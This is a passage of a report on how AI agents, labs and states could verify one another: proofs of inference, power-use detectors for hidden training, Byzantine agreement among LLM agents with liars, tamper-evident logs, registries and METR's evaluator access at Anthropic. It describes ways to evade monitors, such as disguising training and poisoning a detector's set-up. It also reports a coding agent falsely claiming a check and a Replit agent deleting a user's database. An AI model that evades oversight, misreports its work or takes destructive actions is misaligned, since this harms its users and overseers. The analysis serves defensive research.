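The standard also lets users rate agents but bars owners from rating their own. An owner can evade this rule by creating other identities, and posting a rating typically costs about five cents or less. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as taking part in coordinated fake reviewing. A third part of the standard, meant for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

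A signature can also show that somebody authorised an action. In the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, PayPal and others, a signed mandate records what a user allowed an agent to buy. Hu and Rong note that the mandate does not show whether the agent reasoned correctly. A draft framework published through the IETF, which develops Internet standards, likewise separates five concepts that people now confuse: identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust. The draft is one contributor's proposal, not an adopted standard.

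Proofs of computation address a different worry, for instance that a company charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, and it can keep parts of the computation secret. The main drawback for language models is that these proofs take a long time to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token (a word or part of a word) from a small 7-billion-parameter model. With another system, a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to keep up with a conversation.

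Running the model again and comparing the answers takes much less computation, but the answers often differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how busy the server is. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

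Their own method avoids most of this problem. The verifier feeds the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. An early difference therefore can't throw off everything after it. The provider and verifier also use the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices in advance. Each possible token i then gets a score

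z(i) = ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the model's score for the token, g(i) is a random number determined by the seed, and T controls how much randomness affects the choice. The model picks the token with the highest z. The verifier subtracts the z of the token the provider reported from the z of the token it would have picked. The gap is zero if the two tokens match, and usually small if they differ only because rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens scored highest. If the provider ran a different model, the gaps are larger, which becomes clear when the verifier averages over many tokens.

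More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. The method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different types of chip.

The method detects both mistakes and fraud without having to distinguish between them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. However, the verifier needs its own copy of the model, which a developer will rarely give to a rival.

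Hardware attestation requires less computation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a secure chip. When a program is loaded into the chip's protected area, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with that key. The other party then compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. Both parties have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. According to Hu and Rong, an agent may also prove only the actions that make it look good. A lab that runs ten safety tests and reports one is being selective in the same way. A protocol can avoid this problem by requiring proof of every action of a certain kind.

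Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." They conclude that no single mechanism is enough and recommend stricter checks for more dangerous actions. A harmless query might need only the agent's description of itself, while a large payment would need proofs, a deposit and firm limits on what the agent can do. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test whether agents cooperate better under such rules.

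Even together, these checks would have missed many of the failures in earlier sections. The maze agent that swapped its rows and columns could have signed its coordinates and attested the program that produced them, and the coordinates would still have been wrong. In *CooperBench*, letting agents read each other's files or run tests on the merged program would probably have helped more than any cryptography.

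### Checking a training run

Proposals for checking developers and states focus mostly on chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy without leaving a trace, whereas advanced AI chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features.

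Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer's declared models and outputs really come from the code and data it named?
- Do those models meet the agreed rules, for instance by passing certain tests?
- Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

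A careful cheat will exploit the question that inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would detect a violation 95% of the time on each of the first three questions but 40% of the time on the fourth, they would catch this cheat only 40% of the time.

To help answer the first question, a developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether they arrive at the next copy. A random sample of 300 intervals would include at least one fake 95% of the time if the developer had faked 1% of them, but only 26% of the time if it had faked 0.1%. This is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

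An accurate record of one training run doesn't show whether the chips also did other work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a hash and a time for all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but reveals practically nothing about its content. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The design is schematic, and it doesn't cover hidden data centres or specify which work to allow.

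Power use is another source of evidence, and inspectors can measure it without seeing any code or data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model (inference), and fitted a detector to these permitted activities. The detector flagged any current that looked different from them, so it needed no examples of cheating.

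The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid short bursts of training among permitted work, it flagged all 188, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate 1,000 chips would produce over 100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because large training runs use many chips at once. The experiment also used a tiny model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector.

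An international agreement might allow only a meter where electricity enters a building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. A simulated meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

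The only disguise that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing power to get the same result. If only one monitored day in 1,000 involved training disguised this way, about half the alarms would be false. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector, and that they have not tested it on a real data centre.

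### Finding hidden data centres

These checks don't help if a cheat trains its model somewhere inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that hidden facilities are the most likely point of failure. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could also be traced, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

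Satellites can usually spot a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit) because it needs large and unusual cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit into a shipping container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the chips. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

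If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site of this size, with 10,000 chips, could perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Four of the eight proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, so a site barely large enough to detect could exceed the two lower limits. Even 1,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a month.

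### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions.

| Layer | What it would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records that chips make of their own activity | One side may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
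| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying of various kinds | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Using several layers makes cheating harder. If each of the six layers caught a violation half the time and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But more layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer independently and wrongly flagged an honest country 5% of the time, at least one of the six would do so 26% of the time.

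In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could introduce the three layers based on people fairly quickly, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimated which kinds of agreement that states might make could already be verified, and which could be verified after five years of serious effort.

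| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of risks, or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on the pace of training would fall under the fourth row. Five years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that states need not wait for ideal technology, because more access can often make up for its absence. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre don't have to infer everything from its power use. If they are right, the short-term obstacle is as much political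 as technical.

Some verification equipment is now being tested. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo makes verification equipment and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, so it benefits if verification looks feasible. Tests by a team trying to break the equipment should therefore count for more than the manufacturer's own account.

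### Limits and replies

The most obvious objection to verification is that labs and governments cannot open their systems to rivals without giving away secrets. Harack and colleagues regard this as the central political problem for some agreements. They propose running agreed tests on secret models in a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, and releasing only the results. Power meters and hashes also reveal little. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification can leak sensitive information or concentrate power, especially if the equipment can also shut down a country's chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

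Better algorithms weaken verification without leaving much physical trace. If the computing power needed for a dangerous ability fell to a third each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,200 in four years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and monitor each known chip, however little computing power a violation needs. This protects against cheating with known chips, but not with chips already hidden when the agreement began.

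Intentions are even harder to observe. Sensors may show that a lab trained nothing this month, but not whether it plans to start next month. An agreement can avoid part of this problem by regulating actions, if monitoring detects breaches quickly enough that labs don't gain from cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

That still requires a rule that targets the right action. AI that helps build its own successors, for instance, does much of its work through inference, which Kimpson's detector treats as permitted. Amodo suggests checking that a company's internal research uses only a particular model that has passed certain tests. Inspectors would then need to confirm which model was used, for instance by re-running samples of its work, and to trust the tests.

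Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verification between states. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, essentially a stag hunt, which verification could resolve. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, as in past cases where verification worked. This seems doubtful now that the same companies develop the most advanced models and sell them to the public. If the states are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, exposing cheating is not enough to resolve it.

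The monitoring equipment also has to be checked. A country may suspect that a foreign supplier has hidden a back door in its chips, and a sensor's accuracy depends on the recordings used to set it up. Kimpson found that some faults in these recordings are easy to notice. When he left out recordings of the idle chip, the detector raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But an operator who secretly trained a model during the set-up could make the detector ignore training. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work made it miss every case of one kind of hidden training, without increasing false alarms.

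Inspectors might test the detector by running some training themselves. This would expose some faulty set-ups but not that one, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

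## Agreement protocols and shared records

Agents and companies can't verify every report they receive, but they can try to make sure that everyone else received the same report and that the sender can't quietly change it later. Agreement protocols and shared records help them do this without having to work out who is honest. Agreement protocols are rules for exchanging messages so that all honest parties end up with the same information, even if some participants lie. A shared record is a log that all parties can read and none can alter unnoticed.

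### Why three generals fail and four succeed

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the classic result on reaching agreement when some participants may lie. In the problem, several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the others, his lieutenants, to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

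Suppose there are only two lieutenants, Anna and Ben. Anna receives an order to attack, and Ben tells her that his order was to retreat. Either the commander is loyal and Ben is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent them different orders. Anna sees the same messages in both cases, and she has to obey a loyal commander, so she must attack whenever the commander tells her to. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make Anna attack while Ben retreats.

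Adding a third lieutenant, Carl, solves the problem. Each lieutenant now tells the other two what order he or she received, and then follows the majority of the three orders. If the commander is loyal and Carl lies, Anna and Ben each count two votes for the real order and one for Carl's false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision.

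In general, N generals can withstand B traitors among them only if N is at least 3B + 1. To see why, suppose some method allowed six generals to withstand two traitors. Each of three generals could then play two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would also work for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible.

| Traitors | Generals needed |
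|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |

Withstanding more traitors also takes more communication. With ten generals, three of them traitors, Lamport and colleagues' procedure takes four rounds and more than 3,000 messages.

### What signatures change

The traitors succeed in the three-general case because nobody can prove what the commander said. If the commander signs each order in a way nobody can forge, and the lieutenants pass on the signed order itself, Ben can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If a traitorous commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", Anna and Ben can detect this by comparing the orders, and then both follow a rule they agreed in advance, such as retreating. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

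Software agents can sign messages with little computation, so the 3B + 1 limit need not apply to them. But Lamport and colleagues also assume that a general can tell when somebody has failed to send a message, which in practice requires a deadline. Language models vary in how long they take to answer, so a short deadline would make a slow but honest agent look like a traitor withholding its message.

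Agreement doesn't make the agreed information true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and the protocol only ensures that every processor uses the same one. They recommend having several sensors, such as several radars in a missile defence system. A lab's report on its own unreleased model is like a reading from a single radar. If OpenAI signed such a report and sent it to every rival, the rivals could confirm that they all had the same text. That would come close to common knowledge of what OpenAI had claimed, but the rivals would know no more about whether the claim was true.

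### Language-model agents in the same situation

Mathematical proofs show that a working procedure exists, but agents may not follow it. As an earlier section described, unaided agents often fail to agree on a number even when none of them lies. Anand and Pappas tested how much a classical procedure can reduce this failure. They asked 15 honest agents, running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, to agree on a number from 0 to 50. They then added liars instructed to pull the honest agents towards opposite ends of the range.

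By the 3B + 1 rule, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven liars, since the group then has 22 members. The agents usually failed with two liars. In some games, Anand and Pappas added a filter, ordinary software that removes the B highest and B lowest numbers from the list before the agent sees it. The table combines their results at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

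| Liars added to the 15 honest agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 of 30 games | not tested |
| 2 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 4 | 8 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Giving the agents more rounds did not reliably help. Randomness seemed to reduce agreement. In games with liars, groups without the filter agreed 13 times out of 20 at the lowest temperature and never at the highest.

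The filter also helped when no agents were lying. When Anand and Pappas set it for six liars but included none, it left each agent with only two or three numbers from the middle of the list. All ten groups agreed, compared with six of ten without the filter. Ten games is a small sample, but the result suggests that the filter works partly by making the decision easier, not just by keeping out lies.

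The agents could have solved this problem without a filter. Unlike the traitorous commander, every agent, liars included, had to send the same number to everybody, so all the agents saw the same list. If each had moved to the middle number on it, the group would have agreed after one round. The agents' weak skills explain the failures at least as well as the liars do.

This also helps explain why the filter kept working with more liars than the 3B + 1 rule allows. Another reason, according to Anand and Pappas, is that their liars, which did not know about the filter, pushed towards the extremes, where it removes numbers. Anand and Pappas warn that a cleverer liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

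### Scoring answers

Agents seldom need to agree on an arbitrary number. More often they have several answers to a question and want the best one, although some of the agents may be lying. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose a system called DecentLLMs for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Worker agents answer the question separately, without seeing each other's answers.
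2. Each worker sends its answer to a group of evaluator agents, using a protocol that prevents it from giving different evaluators different answers.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contradicts itself.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them using the geometric median.
5. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and the evaluators record the answers and scores on a blockchain.

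The median limits how far a lying evaluator can shift the combined score. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer total scores of 80, 85 and 90, and two liars give it 0. The average is 51, but the median is 80. The geometric median extends this to several criteria by finding the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores.

On 100 exam questions, the system chose a correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two older kinds of system, in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They got the older systems' scores by assuming that the leader would propose the worst answer that could still win the vote, rather than by running the systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of how such systems usually perform.

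Jo and Park tested resistance to lying on a single question, with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of liars who gave full marks to a bad worker and none to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six liars but chose the bad worker's answer with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. Honest evaluators' scores vary, so a slightly smaller group of liars giving identical scores can pull the geometric median more strongly towards their own. The bad worker's answers were also easy to spot, because Jo and Park simulated lying by inserting advertisements and changing numbers.

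*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that needs no separate evaluators. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Among the answers it scores below its own, it discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number F, which is how many bad neighbours it expects. It then revises its answer using those that remain, and the process repeats for six rounds. Unlike the number filter, the protocol discards only low-scoring answers, because an agent has no reason to suspect an answer that it scored highly itself.

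The main difference from an earlier protocol, CP-WBFT, is who judges how reliable an answer is. In CP-WBFT, the sender reports its own confidence, so a liar can claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested both protocols on groups of seven agents. Each group in the table had four strong honest agents. The other three were two weaker honest agents and one liar in the first three tests, and three liars in the last.

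| Strong agents' model | Test | Honest majority correct, sender reports confidence | Honest majority correct, receiver scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics problems | 49% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | Common-sense questions | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 mathematics contest | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HMMT-25 mathematics contest | 10% | 93% |

A group of seven with three liars is smaller than the ten that the 3B + 1 rule requires. But the rule applies to generals who have only each other's word, whereas an agent can check a mathematical argument for itself. Much of the protocol's success therefore comes from agents checking arguments, and the protocol would probably help less with claims they can't check, such as what another lab's agents did last week.

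Even a good protocol may only limit the damage from communicating with liars. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly before they communicated and 93% of them afterwards, so they would have done better to ignore the other agents. In the other three tests in the table, the strong agents also finished slightly less accurate than they began, while the weaker honest agents improved. Both groups improved in one test, which used small Qwen models on a larger set of mathematics problems. The protocol also takes a lot of computation, since seven agents and six rounds require 91 model calls for each question. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of liar, which repeated a weak model's answer and claimed full confidence.

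### When honest agents make the same mistake

All these protocols assume that at most a certain number of participants are faulty. This is reasonable if faults are independent. If each of seven agents has a separate 20% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, a majority will be wrong only 3.3% of the time. But if the seven are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, a majority will be wrong 20% of the time, so voting is no more accurate than asking one agent. An attack that works on one copy may also work on all of them, so the number of faulty agents could jump from none to seven.

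Agents built on different models can share errors too. In Jo and Park's resistance test, the honest evaluators ran on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. One worker's wrong answer got a combined score of 83, and two evaluators using models from different companies gave it 100. Another worker's correct answer got only 56. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so the system still succeeded, but no rule for combining scores can fix scores that are wrong in the same direction. The test used only one question, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

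### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

After something goes wrong, the parties often disagree about who said or did what. An append-only log could settle some of these disputes. Anyone with permission can add entries to it, but nobody can remove them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built such a log for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Each entry records what action an agent proposed, whether another agent requested it, which rules and people approved it, what command ran and what changed as a result.

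Each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. In a test of ten positions in the log, this hash chain caught every reordering of entries and 90% of edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash.

The log also groups its entries into batches of 100 and repeatedly combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole batch. With this structure, known as a Merkle tree, the log detected all edits and deletions. Anyone who knows the final hash can confirm that an entry belongs to the batch by using about seven other hashes instead of reading all 100 entries. Even for a log of 80 million events, a proof takes only about three kilobytes, according to earlier work cited in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026).

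Neither technique stops a log's owner from keeping two logs, each consistent by itself, and showing one to each party, just as the traitorous commander sent two different orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore publish each batch's final hash on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same one. This exposed every forked log in their test. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, compared with almost $6,900 on Ethereum itself.

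A log of this kind can also make agreement easier. Zhang describes earlier work that gave each participant a small trusted memory it could add to but not rewrite. This prevented participants from telling different stories to others and raised the share of liars that a standard protocol could withstand from one third to one half.

But a log proves only that somebody recorded a statement and that nobody has changed it since. When one of the coding agents in *CooperBench* reported a check that the merged program didn't contain, such a log would have preserved the false report. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder can't guarantee that every action reaches the log, and that entries written after an attacker takes over the computer may be false.

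One way to make log entries more reliable is to have someone other than the agent write them. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that an agent's record of its own behaviour is unreliable because a fault that makes the agent misbehave may also corrupt its log. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that an agent contacts writes the receipt. The agent presents a signed token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service uses this key to encrypt a description of what it observed, so that only the owner can read it, then signs the result and posts it to a public log. The agent never has the service's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt.

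The protocol covers only services that choose to take part, and Figuera admits that none has a reason to yet. A service can also collude with whoever runs the agent. An agent that breaks into a service instead of presenting a token would leave no receipt, although that is when the owner would most want one.

Logs would make labs' warnings more credible if labs could not leave anything out. A rival discounts an alarming test result if it suspects that the lab ran many tests and reported only that one. A lab could address this suspicion by entering every test in a public log before running it, but the rival would also need some assurance that the lab had run no unlogged tests. The methods for monitoring data centres described in the last section could help provide that assurance.

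Web browsers already depend on shared logs through Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Zhang writes that it protects billions of certificates. Logs for AI agents are much less advanced. The flight recorder is a prototype, Sello is a draft, and companies mostly use tools that let the operator edit its own records.

The law may slowly change this. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act does not require companies to protect the logs cryptographically. *The 2026 Singapore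 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends protecting logs against tampering. It makes whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping logs consistent across organisations. But when rival companies' agents interact, one of the rivals may run that system, or there may be no one running it.

### Registries and reputation scores

An agent that meets an unfamiliar agent might want to know how that agent has treated others. The ERC-8004 registries described in the last section are the largest attempt to supply this information. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

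When Xiong and colleagues examined the registries in May, 1% of the digital wallets on Ethereum owned 58.5% of the agents registered there. Almost half of Ethereum's agents came from bulk registrations, in one case 182 at a time.

The ratings are also unreliable. They measure different things, such as how often an agent is online or how often it succeeds, so a combined score means little. More than 98% of the ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's score above 90. After Xiong and colleagues removed ratings from reviewers who appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base, another blockchain, had no ratings left.

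The blockchain does its job in all of this. It protects the fake ratings from tampering just as well as the real ones.

AgentValve limits how much honest agents can lose to strangers. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to agents it knows, and a buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of these links. If the only links between honest agents and a group of cheats are two links of $10 each, the honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at any time. The cheats can't raise this limit by creating thousands of extra identities and vouching for each other, because every payment from the honest agents still has to pass through those two links.

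A payment temporarily uses up trust along its chain. The trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or has no strong opinion, but it is permanently lost if the buyer complains. Cheats could exploit this by buying from honest sellers and then complaining to destroy trust between honest agents. The system limits the damage by making cheats pay honest sellers first and by restricting the length of the chains. With a limit of four links, for example, each dollar that cheats pay to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust among honest agents.

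In simulations, losses stayed within the limit even when attackers created 10,000 false identities, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The system doesn't work out whether a complaint is true. It also needs a starting set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, and buyers must trust whoever chose them.

### Incident registers for AI companies

A shared register of incidents could help AI companies see how widespread a problem is. A trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may also work on another's, and neither lab would know this if both kept their reports private. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that labs send structured reports to a government clearinghouse, which would look for patterns across companies and pass each report to specialists who can respond. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping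 control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. The clearinghouse would raise an alarm if the same trick worked on two labs' systems within a certain period.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no register where the leading labs must record their incidents for rivals to read. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Mehta notes that tools a company builds only for internal use are largely exempt. In the United States, neither of the federal agencies Mehta suggests for the job can demand reports. California's reporting requirement apparently did not cover OpenAI's undisclosed incidents.

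Public collections of AI incidents depend on people choosing to report them. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's live database. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the case, but the main source that Bindschaedler and colleagues cite is a post on X by the user, Jason Lemkin. When an incident stays inside a company, there may be no outsider to report it.

A voluntary register can also put honest labs at a disadvantage. If two labs each have ten incidents in a year, and one reports nine while the other reports two, the more honest lab looks more than four times as dangerous. Its managers may decide to report less next year. Mehta proposes giving the authorities strong audit powers and penalising misreporting. Without such powers, a short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety.

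Reports from victims and outside researchers would help too, for the same reason that Figuera wants services to write the receipts. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers could have reported the OpenAI agents they found on a German website. A register that accepted such reports would not depend on labs alone for its information.

A more useful register is also more dangerous to publish, because attackers as well as defenders can use a description of a trick that works on several labs' models. Cryptography offers partial protection. The flight recorder, for example, encrypts the content of each entry with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the records an auditor checks still show the names of the tools an agent used and the times of its actions. A court could also demand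 the key to a whole batch.

Under Mehta's proposal, labs would publish their safety-evaluation results and incident counts, and send detailed reports to the clearinghouse and its specialists. Those reports would leave out model weights and commercial secrets, but the labs would still have to trust the government with the rest. Mehta warns that officials could use the reports to spy on what the labs can do, or to retaliate against companies that have fallen out of favour. The proposal would restrict by law what officials may do with the reports and require legislators to renew the scheme regularly. A lab that doubts those protections has much the same reason to withhold information as one that fears its rivals.

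## Trusted arbiters: evaluators, standards bodies and governments

A lab that will not show its records to a rival, or to a government it fears, may still show them to somebody both sides trust. An arbiter is a third party whose findings on disputed facts both sides agree to accept. In 2026, the main candidates were nonprofit evaluators, but people also proposed an industry body and a government agency. For disputes between software agents, the arbiter could be another AI model.

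### What an arbiter adds

Somebody has to interpret the evidence that checks and logs produce. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a doubling. METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

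A signature or hash would not have exposed this problem, because the public statement was defensible and nobody had altered a record. METR and Anthropic also interpreted some of the same data differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

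Arbiters can also see information that developers withhold from rivals. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

Finally, an arbiter gives everyone the same finding at the same time, which greatly reduces the trust that a joint plan needs. In the ten-lab stag hunt described earlier, a lab should hold back only if it is at least 87% confident that each of its nine rivals will too. Suppose instead that the labs hold back only if an arbiter inspects all ten and announces that they are all ready to do so. A lab that believes the announcement with probability r expects a payoff of 10r from holding back and 3 from releasing, so it should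 hold back if r is above 0.30. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a lab that believed the announcement would still gain by releasing, so the arbiter would also need some way to penalise it.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Since October, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details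 when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing what was redacted.

Evaluators had to negotiate for such terms. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." But sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic's position apparently softened within three days. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods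 and conclusions.

Newer partners get weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, is in this tier.

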